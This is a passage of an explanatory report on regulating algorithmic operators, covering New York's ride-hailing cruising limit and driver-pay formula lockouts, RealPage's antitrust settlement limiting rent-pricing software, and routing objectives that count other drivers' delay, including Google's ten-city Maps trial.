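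The city's study had compared three policies, and its model predicted that only the cruising limit would greatly reduce the hours that for-hire vehicles spend in central Manhattan without worsening drivers' pay, fares or waits in the outer boroughs. Nobody could test this forecast, because Uber and Lyft's challenge succeeded before the limit took effect. In *Zehn-NY LLC v New York City Taxi & Limousine Commn* (2019), the judge who had upheld the license cap two months earlier annulled the cruising limit as "arbitrary and capricious". The city appealed but withdrew the appeal in 2021 (*Zehn-NY LLC v New York City Taxi & Limousine Commission*, Appellate Division, First Department, 2021).

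The judge's first objection was that the city had given no rational basis for counting the drive to a pickup, since its own explanation blamed congestion on waiting cars. This may be a fair criticism of the explanation, but it seems wrong about traffic, because a car on its way to a rider takes up as much road as one that is circling. A rule that counted only waiting would also reward the worst dispatching. In the invented district, the fleet with one idle car would score best, although 57 of its 100 cars are driving to pickups.

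The judge's objection to the 31% limit is harder to answer. The commission had studied limits of 31%, 26% and 21%, and an official said it chose 31% to get meaningful results without harming the companies too much. The judge wanted the commission to derive the limit from its analysis instead of starting with it. He also noted that the commission expected waits to rise by about 13%, probably more in the middle of the zone, and that it hadn't given the companies the economic modeling behind the rule. A city that tries again could publish how much delay each possible limit would prevent and how much waiting it would add.

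### How lockouts satisfied the driver-pay formula

Since February 2019, New York has also set a minimum that Uber and Lyft must pay drivers for each trip. The formula rewards utilization, the share of drivers' time on the apps that they spend with a passenger. Until 2025 it was

$$\text{minimum pay} = \frac{a \times \text{miles} + b \times \text{minutes}}{U}$$

where $a$ and $b$ are rates per mile and per minute and $U$ is the utilization rate. If drivers have a passenger half the time, a trip worth $20 at the basic rates has to pay $40, which covers the unpaid time around it. The lower the utilization, the more each trip costs the company, so the formula gives companies a reason to keep drivers busy. In Appellate Division, First Department's *Matter of Tri-City, LLC v New York City Taxi & Limousine Commn* (2020), the court accepted this incentive as a rational basis for the rule.

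Economists James Parrott and Michael Reich, whom the city had commissioned, expected companies to respond mainly by taking on fewer new drivers. They also mentioned more shared rides and better queuing of drivers' next trips. The commission says the companies kept adding drivers for years, and shared rides fell by about 95%.

Each January the commission calculated the industry-wide rate for the previous year. If it was at least 53%, the formula set $U$ at 58% for the next year; otherwise it used the actual rate. A drop from 53% to 52.9% would therefore have raised the minimum pay for the $20 trip from $34.48 to $37.81, or nearly 10%. In the year to April 2024, the rate was 53.3%, so a small decline could have raised the companies' costs substantially.

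That May, Uber began shutting drivers out of its app at random times, and Lyft followed, according to Transport Topics' *NYC Sets Smaller Driver Pay Raise After Uber, Lyft Resistance*. A driver without access to the app has no passenger, but doesn't count as waiting for one either. An invented example shows how little time the companies needed to remove:

| | No lockouts | 20 empty hours locked out |
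|---|---|---|
| Hours with a passenger | 520 | 520 |
| Hours on the app | 1,000 | 980 |
| Measured utilization | 52% | 53.1% |
| Rate in next year's formula | 52% | 58% |
| Minimum pay for the $20 trip | $38.46 | $34.48 |

Removing 2% of the hours from the record cuts next year's minimum pay by 10%, even though the company serves the same riders and no driver is any busier. The companies met the requirement as written by reducing the hours in the denominator instead of finding more work for their existing drivers.

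Uber said it had limited access "during times of low demand" and that drivers took home more money on average (West Hawaii Today, 2024). But Bloomberg's reporters found lockouts at practically every hour of every day, including peak hours (GIJN's *The Data Investigator’s Toolkit*). They also estimated that without the lockouts the companies would probably have had to pay tens or even hundreds of millions of dollars more, according to an article republished by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. Lyft's policy chief, Jeremy Bird, wrote that the company disliked the practice too. The commission's chair, David Do, testified that the lockouts were mainly meant to inflate the utilization rate artificially (citymeetings.nyc's *Driver lockouts and proposed rule changes*, 2025). The threshold and the lockouts' timing make Do's account more convincing than Uber's.

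Drivers bore the cost, since many had bought or rented a car expecting to work full shifts. Some told reporters that they lost nearly half their income. In the summer of 2024, the city announced a deal that Mayor Eric Adams said would end the lockouts. According to amNewYork, a drivers' group called the deal "phony" because Uber would stop only if Lyft locked out more of its own drivers to raise its rate. In September, Documented's *Uber Still Locks Drivers Out Of The App Despite NYC Deal* (2024) reported that Uber was still locking drivers out.

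Lockouts may have helped or harmed other road users, depending on what the locked-out drivers did. Drivers who parked or went home reduced the number of empty cars on the streets, which was the aim of the annulled cruising limit, but those who kept driving on the other company's app did not. The commission warned that if locked-out drivers flood a competing app, the company that runs it is more likely to lock out drivers too. Nobody seems to have measured how far locked-out drivers drove.

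### Repairing the formula

The commission's change to the rule took effect in August 2025, according to its page *Driver Pay (High-Volume For-Hire Vehicles)* (2025). The company must now give a driver 72 hours' notice before restricting access on a given day. Once a driver logs in, the company must keep the app open to that driver for 16 hours, except in cases such as misconduct. Each violation carries a $500 fine.

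The new formula also uses separate occupancy rates for time and distance. New York's drivers had a passenger for 53.3% of their time but 68.5% of their miles, because many of them wait without driving. The old formula divided the per-mile rate by the time-based figure, so it overstated their empty miles. Measured by distance, they drove empty for 31.5% of their miles, close to the one-third in Toronto.

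Most importantly, the commission no longer recalculates these rates automatically and can change them only through a new rulemaking with public comment. This removes most of the incentive to lock drivers out, but also most of the incentive to keep them busy. A company that adds thousands of idle drivers now pays the same minimum per trip as before, at least until the commission revises the rates. The pay floor still protects drivers' pay on each trip, but it does much less to reduce the number of empty cars.

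Lyft warned that higher pay would force it to raise prices, which would reduce demand and might lead it to remove drivers from its platform. The commission answered that it had heard such warnings for almost seven years without seeing enough evidence for them. Ride-hailing trips have kept growing since the change, which is evidence against a large loss of demand, although trips might have grown faster without the change.

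### Quotas for electric trips

Another New York rule requires Uber and Lyft to send at least 25% of their trips in 2026 to electric or wheelchair-accessible cars. The commission points out that a company could meet this target without converting any cars, by directing more requests to the electric cars it already has. A dispatch program would do this by passing over a nearby gasoline car and sending an electric one from farther away, which makes the drive to the pickup longer.

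A limit on emissions per passenger-mile would account for empty miles. Suppose a gasoline car emits 400 grams of CO2 a mile and drives 2.8 miles empty for each 5-mile ride with one passenger. It emits 624 grams per passenger-mile, and halving the empty miles would cut this to 512. But if the rule counts only tailpipe emissions, it stops discouraging empty miles once the fleet is electric, as Waymo's is, even though those miles still delay other road users.

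### Closing streets to diverted traffic

Towns have mostly tried to control navigation apps by changing the streets. Closing a street removes it from an app's options, while speed bumps, slower signals and turn restrictions add travel time, which makes the app less likely to route drivers along it.

Residents first tried to fool the apps with false accident reports. This failed because other users' phones soon showed traffic moving freely, according to Reason's *The War on Waze*. Fremont, California, then delayed traffic signals on its main boulevards and banned some turns at rush hour. Leonia, the New Jersey town beside the approach to the George Washington Bridge, closed many of its streets to nonresidents during commuting hours and imposed heavy fines.

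The closure reduced traffic on Leonia's residential streets, according to Reason, a libertarian magazine that opposes such measures and so had no motive to exaggerate their success. It gives no traffic counts, so the size of the drop is unclear. Some local businesses reported sales drops of up to 40%. When nonresidents are banned, it is hard to tell a commuter avoiding the highway from a customer on the way to a shop. The town also faced a lawsuit for closing public roads.

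A closure may also just move the traffic to another street. Suppose a jammed highway takes 30 minutes, a street in one town takes 26, and a street in the next town takes 27. If the first town closes its street, the app sends drivers to the second, and they lose only a minute. The drivers stay on the highway only if both towns close their streets. Techdirt's *Why Navigation Apps, Working Properly, Can Make Traffic Flows Worse* says that towns near Leonia followed its example and also lost customers. In San Francisco, drivers responded to a redesigned intersection in Glen Park by taking narrower streets nearby.

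Adrian Moore, a transportation expert at the foundation that publishes Reason, blames congestion for diverted traffic and argues that apps merely let drivers escape it. He would rather charge drivers to use the highway and redesign busy roads. He is right that an app would rarely send anyone through Leonia when the highway flows freely. But residents still bear noise and danger when the highway is jammed, and a toll on the highway alone could divert more drivers onto their streets unless it covered a long enough stretch.

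When a street is closed, only drivers have to comply. The app company pays no fine if it keeps recommending the street, but it has its own reason to stop, because tickets would annoy its users.

### What each rule requires a regulator to observe

| Rule | What the regulator must observe | A way to comply that misses the aim | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| License cap | Number of licensed cars | Use each car for more hours; forward requests to taxis | In force |
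| Cruising limit | Each car's location and whether it has a passenger | Wait just outside the zone; favor long or slow rides | Annulled before it began |
| Pay formula until 2025 | Time on the app, with and without a passenger | Lock out idle drivers | Replaced after the lockouts |
| Electric-trip quota | Type of car used for each trip | Send electric cars from farther away | In force |
| Leonia's closure | Whether each driver lives in town | Divert to the next town | Less traffic on residential streets, some lost sales |

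The license cap is the easiest limit to enforce because the city issues the licenses. It is also the least closely tied to the harm, since a car in Staten Island at midnight counts as much as one in Midtown at five in the afternoon. The cruising limit was more closely tied to the harm but needed far more data. Companies had to report the position of every available car at least once a minute. When a driver had two apps open, the commission would have had to divide the waiting time between the companies in proportion to their trips in the zone.

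Detailed data doesn't help if the operator controls what is counted. The pay formula failed because a company could end a driver's "available" time by changing its own software, while the car and driver stayed where they were. The commission now requires companies to record why a driver became unavailable, and one of the listed reasons is "supply management".

A robotaxi operator could do the same thing by marking a waiting car as out of service or returning to its depot. A limit on empty robotaxis would be harder to evade if it counted every mile and minute on a public street without a passenger, whatever status the operator assigned to the car.

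## Limits on the data and features of pricing software

In November 2025 RealPage settled the US Justice Department's antitrust case over its rent-setting software by accepting detailed limits on the data the software may use and how it may turn that data into a recommended rent. RealPage paid no penalty and admitted no wrongdoing, according to The Real Deal's *RealPage settles DOJ antitrust suit* (2025).

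### Why a charge fits poorly

A congestion charge works because too many cars use a busy road. Landlords who coordinate leave too many flats empty, and a tax on rents would make that problem worse. In the earlier example with two sellers, if both maximize their joint profit, a tax of 0.1 on each sale leads them to raise the price from 1 to 1.05 and sell 5% less. Economists usually correct a shortfall with a subsidy, but bringing the price down to the competitive 0.667 would take a subsidy of 0.667 per sale, paid to the sellers who had been overcharging.

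A fixed tax on software licenses wouldn't change the most profitable price. Each seller earns 0.056 more by coordinating than by competing, so if the tax is lower than that, both pay it and keep charging 1. If it is higher, they give up the software. The tax then works like a ban, and it also ends the faster rent cuts that the software allows in downturns.

The harm comes from weaker competition. Renters often compare several buildings, and the Justice Department's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2026) on the landlord Willow Bridge argues that landlords who can't use one another's private data compete harder for them. Limiting the data can restore that competition, which a tax does not do.

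Damages work somewhat like a charge imposed after the harm. Renters sued RealPage and about 50 large apartment companies, and a federal court has approved settlements worth nearly $360 million (Strupp, 2026, *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*). The settlements cover leases from October 2018 to November 2025 (Angeion Group's settlement website, *In re RealPage, Inc., Rental Software Antitrust Litigation (No. II)*). The fund equals about three months of the lower of Calder-Wang and Kim's estimates, $1.3 billion a year, although that estimate includes other vendors' software. If the estimate is roughly right, payments of this size are a weak deterrent.

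### Court approval

The Justice Department received eight public comments on the RealPage settlement and continued to support it (Justice Department, *Response to Public Comments*, 2026). A federal judge in North Carolina approved the settlement in May 2026 (Dixon, *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*, May 19, 2026).

The approval of the RealPage settlement seems to have been final, though the reports differ. MLex's *RealPage settlement with US DOJ, states gets final approval* (2026), dated May 18, has "final" in its headline but "preliminary" in its summary. The Charlotte station WSOC-TV calls the approved document a final judgment. It also reports that the settlement binds only the Justice Department and RealPage, and that North Carolina's own case was still active. The Justice Department's *Proposed Final Judgment* (2026) for Willow Bridge, filed on July 6, refers to a RealPage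 judgment "entered" in the case but gives no date.

### Current data from competing buildings

The Justice Department's *Proposed Final Judgment* (2025) sets out RealPage's obligations. It distinguishes runtime, when the software calculates a rent for a building, from training, when RealPage uses past records to adjust the software's models.

At runtime, RealPage may no longer use nonpublic data from other owners' buildings, including the rents tenants actually pay, private discounts, applications, occupancy and the settings landlords choose in the software. It may still use public data, including asking rents, advertised discounts and whatever a landlord would tell someone who plausibly claims to be looking for a flat.

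This clause protects secret discounts. Suppose a landlord advertises a flat at $2,000 a month but quietly gives new tenants one month free, so they pay an average of $1,833 a month over a year. If pricing software has data on the true rent, it can lower competitors' rents in response, which makes the discount less worthwhile. It can't do this with only the advertised figure, so the landlord has a better chance of winning tenants with the discount.

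Advertised price cuts are still visible, so software can learn to punish them, as in Calvano and colleagues' experiments, or respond to them within the hour, as in Brown and MacKay's study.

The runtime rule also has exceptions. If a building lacks two years of its own records and the building's owner has no comparable building, RealPage may use another owner's data. That data must come from outside the building's metropolitan area, and RealPage can't use the same data for two competing owners in that area. A second exception covers landlord surveys from before October 2024.

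A third exception, which may matter more, excludes what landlords type in about their competitors from the definition of prohibited data. RealPage can't show these entries to other landlords or train models on them, but it can use them to recommend a rent to the landlord who entered them. The Justice Department's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025) acknowledges that such entries have included confidential information. If five landlords phone one another every week and enter what they learn, the software can again work with private data from all five. The calls might break antitrust law, but someone would have to discover them.

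The American Antitrust Institute (2026), a nonprofit that favors strict enforcement, also criticizes the definition of a "subject property". If the term means the one building whose rent the software is calculating, the software can't use any other owner's data. If it means all buildings that use the software, the rule excludes only data from landlords who aren't clients, and RealPage could go on pooling its clients' data. The institute considers the first reading more plausible, and the Justice Department's explanation supports that reading by describing recommendations based only on an owner's own private data and public information.

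### Old data in training

RealPage may still train its models on other landlords' private data if the data are at least 12 months old and don't come from active leases. Any lease whose record is at least 16 months old counts as inactive. The most common lease lasts 12 months, and only about 7% last longer, so the rule keeps nearly all current rents out of the models.

Another clause limits which models may use private rents. AI Demand predicts whether a prospective tenant will apply for a flat, and AI Supply I predicts, before the landlord has approved a new rent, whether a current tenant will renew. Neither may use other landlords' rents. AI Supply II may, because it makes its renewal predictions after the landlord has approved an offer, and it needs to learn how tenants respond to different rents.

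The age limit stops the models from learning what competitors charge this month, but they can still learn how tenants generally react to rent increases, which changes slowly. If 5% more tenants moved out after a certain increase last year, a similar increase will probably have a similar effect this year.

Old data can even preserve high prices. Suppose the two sellers have long raised and lowered their prices together. At a common price $p$, each sells

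$$1 - p + 0.5p = 1 - 0.5p$$

A model trained on these records without the competitor's price estimates that raising the price by 0.1 reduces sales by 0.05, but a seller that raised its price alone would lose 0.1. The model therefore calculates profit as $p(1 - 0.5p)$, which is highest at a price of 1, and that is what a monopolist would charge. Such a model needs no current information about the other seller. If both sellers follow such models, their sales match the forecasts, so the mistake doesn't show up in the records.

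Whether AI Supply II has this weakness depends on how it accounts for competitors' rents, which outsiders can't check. Fixing it would require records from a time when landlords changed their rents independently, not just a 12-month wait.

The limits on geography are meant to stop RealPage from using pooled private data to learn how much renters in a particular city will tolerate. Its three existing models are allowed to distinguish between states but not between smaller areas. Future models trained on such data must not distinguish between any areas within the country. The Justice Department reasons that states tend to be larger than local housing markets. The state-level limit is weaker protection where one metropolitan area dominates a state. The judgment also counts the District of Columbia as a state, though it is only part of the Washington metropolitan area.

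RealPage can still train its models on recent local data that are public. The American Antitrust Institute mentions federal statistics on vacancies and Zillow's monthly figures on rents. These show vacancies and rents across a local market, but not a particular competitor's private discounts or upcoming vacancies.

### Features that push rents up

The Justice Department alleged that some features of the software raised rents by design. The settlement restricts them as follows:

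| Feature | New limit | What it blocks | What landlords can still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cap on daily changes | Equally wide for increases and cuts, with a width the landlord sets | Rents that rise quickly and fall slowly | Choose a narrow cap that slows both |
| Lowest and highest rent | The landlord can allow equal room below and above the range | A firm minimum with a flexible maximum | Use a range based on public asking rents |
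| Target number of leases | The software may not reduce it, except by rounding | Keeping flats empty to raise rents | Aim for lower occupancy themselves |
| Increase once enough flats are rented | Uses only the building's own information | Increases based on competitors' data | Charge more when their own building fills up |
| Automatic acceptance | Each landlord must set the conditions | RealPage's settings deciding for many landlords | Accept almost everything |
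| Rejection of a recommendation | No obstacles, and no rewards for accepting | Pressure to follow the vendor | Follow it voluntarily |

The second row addresses what the government called a "hard floor" and a "soft ceiling". If competitors' rents gave a range of $1,800 to $2,200, the software could recommend more than $2,200 in a boom but no less than $1,800 in a slump, even if the landlord would earn most at $1,710. Under the settlement, a landlord who lets recommendations go 5% above the range must be able to let them go 5% below it, down to $1,710.

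The limit on lease targets is most directly related to deadweight loss. But a landlord who expects competitors to hold back units can still do the same.

A monitor will check compliance for three years, at RealPage's expense, and the Justice Department can extend the monitoring by up to 18 months. The department can also inspect the software's code. These checks should make evasion harder than it was under New York's driver-pay formula, which left companies free to change what the regulator measured. But the judgment lasts seven years, so RealPage will probably have no monitor for the last few.

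### Rules for the landlords

The Justice Department also sued six large property managers. The court issued a final judgment covering Greystar in March 2026 (U.S. District Court for the Middle District of North Carolina, *Final Judgment*, 2026) and one covering LivCor by July 1 (Mealey's, *Final Judgment Entered As To LivCor In Rental Market Software Antitrust Dispute*, 2026). The department proposed a settlement with Willow Bridge in July and one with Pinnacle in September (Justice Department, *Competitive Impact Statement* on Pinnacle, 2026).

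Willow Bridge, which manages more than 240,000 apartments, agreed to a settlement that bans outside software trained on other landlords' private data, however old. The settlement exempts any product that complies with the RealPage judgment. The ban alone would be stricter than RealPage's settlement, but the exemption lets Willow Bridge still use RealPage's models. Any other vendor must certify that its product meets one of the two standards. Not requiring a certificate from RealPage makes some sense because the company has its own monitor, but it gives an advantage to the vendor that the government had accused of monopolizing the market.

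### Too weak or too strict

The American Antitrust Institute's main objection is that competitors can coordinate through shared pricing rules without sharing any data. The institute imagines RealPage recommending a 20% increase to every client in a market. Each landlord suspects the others have received similar advice, so all feel safe raising rents by 10%.

The two-seller example shows that this would need little enforcement. If both sellers raise their price by 10% from the competitive level, each earns 4.5% more. If one then cut its price to the level that maximized its own profit, it would gain only another 0.5%. Landlords therefore have little reason to reject recommendations, so the freedom to do so does little good.

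Calder-Wang and Kim's results can't show whether this objection is right, because users of the same software shared both data and pricing rules. The settlement removes most of the cause if the shared data led to the coordination, but much of the effect could survive if the shared rules did. The government told the court that the settlement fully resolves its concerns (Perlman, 2026, *Feds Say RealPage Deal Fixes Rental Pricing Concerns*).

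The institute also points out that the settlement may make the software slower to detect a local downturn, because its models are trained on old, statewide data. The effect is probably small for large buildings, because the software still has their current vacancies and applications. A small building's own data is less informative, because a drop of a few applications may just be chance. Public listings can partly replace pooled data for these buildings, since they show how many flats neighboring landlords are trying to fill.

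Others object to restricting the software at all. Mason (2026), in *Algorithmic Rental Pricing is an Affordable Housing Solution*, blames high rents on a shortage of housing. A shortage probably explains far more of the rent than software does, since Calder-Wang and Kim's estimates of the added markup come to only 1.7% and 3.7% of the average rent. But the markup is still harmful, and building more housing wouldn't require landlords to share private data.

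Terziev and Gulker (2026), in *Rent-setting algorithms require targeted regulation, not new laws*, criticize legislation on the subject as fragmented and vague, which leaves vendors and landlords unsure what is legal. The RealPage settlement is much more specific, down to individual models. The tradeoff is that its limits apply to only one vendor, while a general law can cover all of them.

### How to tell whether a limit lowered rents

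A change in rents after a city bans the software doesn't show whether the ban worked. Suppose the average rent rises from $2,000 to $2,120 in the year after a ban. The ban saved tenants an average of $20 a month if rent would otherwise have reached $2,140, but it had no effect if rent would have reached $2,120 anyway. If rents fell instead, new construction or job losses could be the cause.

The expected effect is also small compared with ordinary changes in rents. If a limit eliminated the entire markup that Calder-Wang and Kim estimate, on the third of apartments that used the software, the average rent would fall by about 0.6% to 1.2%, plus a little more as competitors adjusted. Job growth in a city could easily raise rents enough to hide a change of that size.

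A better test would compare neighborhoods where many buildings use the software with similar ones where few do, before and after a limit takes effect. If the limit ends coordination, the pattern that Calder-Wang and Kim found should reverse, with rents falling and occupancy rising most where adoption was highest. A drop in demand would instead lower both rents and occupancy.

The effects of the RealPage settlement are harder to test than those of a ban in one city because the settlement applies nationwide, which leaves no unaffected American city for comparison. It also lacks a clear starting date. The Real Deal reported that RealPage had already made the required changes when it announced the settlement, while the judgment gives the company 180 days for most of them. A study that used the court's approval in May 2026 as the starting date would count months with the new software as part of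 the period before the change.

### Auditing prices instead of data

A regulator can also look for coordination in the prices themselves, whatever data the software used. The American Antitrust Institute wants the Justice Department to keep monitoring rents in the affected markets and to reopen the case if rents stay above the competitive level. The judgment allows the department to seek further relief for five years if the settlement proves inadequate. But the competitive level has to be estimated, and an auditor who estimates it too high will miss coordination.

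The institute also suggests measuring the software's influence by the gap between the recommended rent and the final one, which is more useful than measuring how often landlords accept the recommendations. A landlord who receives a recommendation of $2,400 and charges $2,300 has formally rejected it, but might have charged $2,200 without it. But a small gap doesn't prove coordination, because a good recommendation for a landlord who competes hard would also be close to the final rent.

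Another possible test uses regret, which is how much more a seller could have earned by charging a different price while its competitors kept theirs. Sellers who compete should have little regret, because each is already charging close to its own best price. When both sellers in the example charge 1, each has a regret of 12.5% of its profit, a strong sign that it isn't pricing in its own immediate interest. The test can detect learned punishments and shared pricing rules even when the sellers exchange no data.

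It is much less sensitive to small markups. If both sellers raise their prices by 10% from the competitive level, their regret is 0.5% of profit. If they raise them by 3.7%, the higher estimate for rents, their regret is less than 0.1% of profit. Errors in the auditor's estimate of demand could easily be larger than that.

A regret test also mostly misses the effect of repricing speed. In the earlier example, one seller reprices weekly and the other responds within the hour. The fast seller has no regret because it always gives its best reply, and the slow seller's regret is below 0.5% of its profit.

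Sellers can also pass the test by misreporting their costs. A seller with no costs has regret at a price of 1, but it can pass by claiming that each sale costs it 0.5, which would make 1 its best reply. An auditor therefore needs reliable figures for what a landlord saves when a flat stands empty.

The auditor also has to know how many tenants a lower rent would have attracted. One option is to use RealPage's own models, which predict applications and renewals. But a model trained on years when landlords moved their rents together may underestimate how many tenants a single landlord would gain by charging less. In the two-seller example, an auditor who relied on such a model would conclude that a price of 1 was each seller's best choice, and would therefore find no regret.

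## Changing what the system is trained or told to optimize

The third correction changes the goal of an operator's program, so that it counts delay to other people when it picks a route or sends out an empty car. Charges and limits leave the goal the same and change what the operator pays or what the program may do. How to change the goal depends on the software. Engineers can add a term to the formula that a planner uses to compute the best plan. A learning agent, which improves by trial and error, needs a different reward. If the program is a language model, the operator can rewrite its written instructions or train it further.

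### Adding other people's time to a planner

Most dispatch models take travel times as given. Wollenstein-Betech, Houshmand and colleagues (2020), in *Congestion-aware Routing and Rebalancing of Autonomous Mobility-on-Demand Systems in Mixed Traffic*, dropped that assumption for a fleet of driverless taxis. In simplified notation, their planner minimizes

$$\sum_e t_e(x_e)\,u_e + \mu \sum_e t_e^0\, r_e$$

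On each road $e$, $u_e$ is the flow of the fleet's customers, $r_e$ is the flow of empty cars driving to where riders need them, and $x_e$ is all traffic, including private cars. The travel time $t_e(x_e)$ comes from the planners' formula. The second term penalizes empty driving, where $t_e^0$ is the travel time when the road is clear and $\mu$ is a small weight.

This planner's model includes the slowdown its cars cause, but it multiplies travel time only by the number of its own customers, so it leaves out the time that private drivers lose. Replacing $u_e$ with $u_e + p_e$, where $p_e$ is the flow of private cars, would include that time.

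In the earlier choice between the busy 10-minute road and an empty side road that takes 13 minutes, a planner that takes travel times as given counts 11.5 minutes for the busy road and picks it. A planner that includes everyone's delay counts 17.5 minutes and picks the side road. If the fleet has a tenth of the cars on the busy road, a planner that includes only the delay to its own fleet counts 12.1 minutes and still picks the busy road. Software that a company describes as "congestion-aware" may therefore do very little for anyone outside the fleet.

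In the model by Wollenstein-Betech and colleagues, private drivers respond by switching to whichever routes are now fastest, and the fleet operator then plans again. In case studies of eastern Massachusetts and New York City, serving everyone by robotaxi could make traffic worse when demand was high, because empty cars made extra trips. Results improved significantly when some customers could walk or use vehicles such as scooters instead. Although a better formula can route empty cars more sensibly, they are still needed when most riders are going the same way.

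### Rewarding a learning agent for its effect on the total

A learning agent repeats whatever brought it a high reward. If the reward is a short trip, the agent learns to drive like a selfish driver. The difference reward, an idea from the researchers David Wolpert and Kagan Tumer, instead pays each agent for what its presence does to the total:

$$D_i = G(z) - G(z_{-i})$$

Here $G$ measures how well the whole system does, $z$ is what all the agents did, and $z_{-i}$ is the same situation without agent $i$.

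Take a version of Pigou's two roads with ten cars. The wide road always takes 60 minutes, and the narrow road takes 6 minutes for each car on it. Let $G$ be minus the total travel time of all ten cars. If $k$ cars use the narrow road, they spend $6k^2$ minutes there in total. Without one of them, the others would spend $6(k-1)^2$ minutes, so that car's difference reward is

$$-\left[6k^2 - 6(k-1)^2\right] = -(12k - 6)$$

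| Choice | Own trip (minutes) | Delay to others (minutes) | Difference reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow road, 5 cars | 30 | 24 | −54 |
| Narrow road, 6 cars | 36 | 30 | −66 |
| Narrow road, 10 cars | 60 | 54 | −114 |
| Wide road | 60 | 0 | −60 |

The fifth car gets a reward of −54 on the narrow road and −60 on the wide road, so it takes the narrow road. The sixth does better on the wide road. The cars therefore settle at five on each road, the system optimum, and the average trip takes 45 minutes. If each car's reward depended only on its own travel time, nine or ten would take the narrow road.

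The difference reward is minus the sum of the car's own travel time and the delay it causes others. This works like a corrective charge, except that the agent loses reward instead of money.

One could also reward every car with $G$ itself. The same choice would still be best for each car, because a car can't affect $G(z_{-i})$, the total without it. But learning would be much harder. If a crash across town delays other drivers by a total of 500 minutes, every car's reward falls by 500, and a car that had just made a good choice would learn that it was a bad one. The crash lowers both terms of the difference reward equally, so it cancels out.

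The second term is also the weak point, because nobody observes what traffic would have been like without a particular car. In a simulation, a program can estimate this by removing the car and recalculating. On real streets, the operator needs a model of how other drivers react. If private drivers fill any space that the fleet frees up on the narrow road, diverting fleet cars doesn't help others, but a reward calculated as if other drivers kept their routes would still send those cars the long way round.

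If $G$ includes only the fleet's time, the agents learn to stay out of one another's way, and they may do so by moving congestion onto everyone else.

### How much weight other drivers need

An operator doesn't have to count other people's time in full. Çolak, Lima and González (2016), in *Understanding congested travel in urban areas*, gave each road the cost

$$t_e + \lambda\, x_e \frac{dt_e}{dx_e}$$

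The first part is the driver's own time, and the second is the delay the driver imposes on others, multiplied by a social weight $\lambda$ between 0 and 1. A driver with a weight of 0 is selfish, and one with a weight of 1 counts other people's time as much as their own.

On a small network like the one in Braess's paradox, a weight of 0.1 achieved almost 40% of the possible saving, and a weight of 0.2 about 60%. At 0.5, traffic had already reached the system optimum.

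Pigou's original two-road example shows why small weights have such a large effect. Suppose there are 100 drivers, all on the narrow road, and the trip takes an hour on either road. Moving one driver to the wide road doesn't lengthen that driver's trip, and the other 99 save 36 seconds each, or about an hour in total. As more drivers move, the narrow road gets faster, so each one loses more time by leaving it. The fiftieth loses more than 29 minutes to save the remaining 50 drivers a total of 30 minutes. The early diversions therefore delay the diverted drivers very little, while the later ones delay them a lot for a small net gain.

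Çolak and colleagues then applied the method to the morning peak in five urban areas, using mobile phone records to estimate where people travel.

| City | Average trip, selfish routes (minutes) | Average trip, system optimum (minutes) | Share of congestion due to selfish routing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rio de Janeiro | 34.7 | 32.1 | 18% |
| San Francisco Bay Area | 33.6 | 31.0 | 21% |
| Boston | 27.5 | 26.2 | 16% |
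| Lisbon | 30.4 | 28.3 | 27% |
| Porto | 19.3 | 18.2 | 28% |

These savings are 5–8% of travel time, well above the 3.8% and 1.2% that Battifarano and Qian calculated for Sioux Falls and Pittsburgh. These estimates may be too high, because the simulated trips took longer than an online map provider's estimates for the same journeys. In all five cities, modest weights achieved a large part of the saving, and more drivers gained time than lost it. The gains and losses varied more at a weight of 1 than at 0.1.

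Another study of Rio compared drivers' usual routes with selfish and altruistic ones, using data from around the 2016 Olympics, some of it from the navigation app Waze. According to the review *The impact of digital navigation on travel behaviour*, usual routes made trips up to 7% longer than either alternative, but it was unclear whether altruistic routes had any advantage over selfish ones. If that is typical, most of the benefit comes from giving drivers traffic information, which apps already do.

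Çolak and colleagues gave every driver the same social weight. In *When Altruism Meets Autonomy*, Wang, He and Li (2026) studied a mix of driverless cars that minimize everyone's delay and human drivers who minimize only their own. Their setting is a stretch of highway where an entrance and an exit are close together. Drivers going straight through can stay in the outer lane, among the merging and exiting cars, or move to the inner lane.

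As the share of driverless cars rose in this model, total delay stayed flat for long stretches and fell only at certain thresholds. When there are too few driverless cars, human drivers' lane choices can cancel out their effect. An operator could therefore adopt a fully social objective, measure no improvement, and wrongly conclude that the objective was useless.

### Google's trial in ten cities

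The best evidence from real traffic comes from a trial in which Google changed the routes that Google Maps recommended in ten large American cities. The results appeared in *Nature Cities* in June 2026. Arora and Kreidieh (2026), both software engineers at Google Research, describe the trial in *The power of collaboration*.

In each city, the researchers picked about 100 road segments that regularly had heavy traffic or bottlenecks. They then made these segments look costlier to the router than they were. If $t_e$ is the estimated time on a segment, the router in effect minimized

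$$\sum_{e \in p} (t_e + k_e)$$

where $k_e$ is an extra cost on the chosen segments and zero everywhere else. The ideal $k_e$ would be the delay that one more car causes there. Google's version was cruder, but it moved the router in the same direction. The router favored alternatives with similar travel times and similar types of road, which should have kept most highway traffic off residential streets.

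The change applied to a whole city at once, on alternating days over six months. It altered the recommended route for under 2% of the trips that Google observed.

| Roads | Median change on days with the new routes |
|---|---|
| Targeted segments, speed | About +2% |
| Targeted segments, fuel consumption rate | −0.5% to −1.0% |
| All affected segments, speed | About +0.35% |
| All affected segments at peak times, speed | +0.5% |

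The affected segments include both the roads that lost cars and the roads that received them. In Atlanta, cars moved from the highway that runs through the center to many roads around the edge of the city, each of which gained a little traffic. Slashdot's *Why Google Told Drivers to Drive a Longer Way On Purpose* (2026) quotes a report by the news site SFGate that the effect was largest in cities such as Los Angeles, where the researchers targeted highways and speeds rose by about 4.6%.

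These gains are small. If the affected roads made up an entire half-hour trip, a 0.35% increase in speed would save about six seconds. The environmental benefit is also small, though estimates differ. Arora and Kreidieh put the potential saving at thousands of tons of greenhouse gases per city per year, while SFGate reports about 1,000 tons a year, roughly what 200 cars emit. But Google got these results by changing a few numbers in a program, without building anything or charging anyone.

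Google's account gives no figure for how much time the diverted drivers lost. The higher average speed doesn't show whether they lost time, because someone who drives faster over a longer distance can still arrive later. Suppose Google diverted 2% of trips and all the others took 0.35% less time. The diverted trips would have to take about 17% longer to cancel the gain. But if the 0.35% saving applied only to the affected roads, and those made up a fifth of a typical trip, an increase of about 3% would be enough, which is one minute on a half-hour trip. "Similar travel times" could easily include a difference of one minute. SFGate reports that travel times fell by 0.7%, but the passage Slashdot quotes doesn't specify whose.

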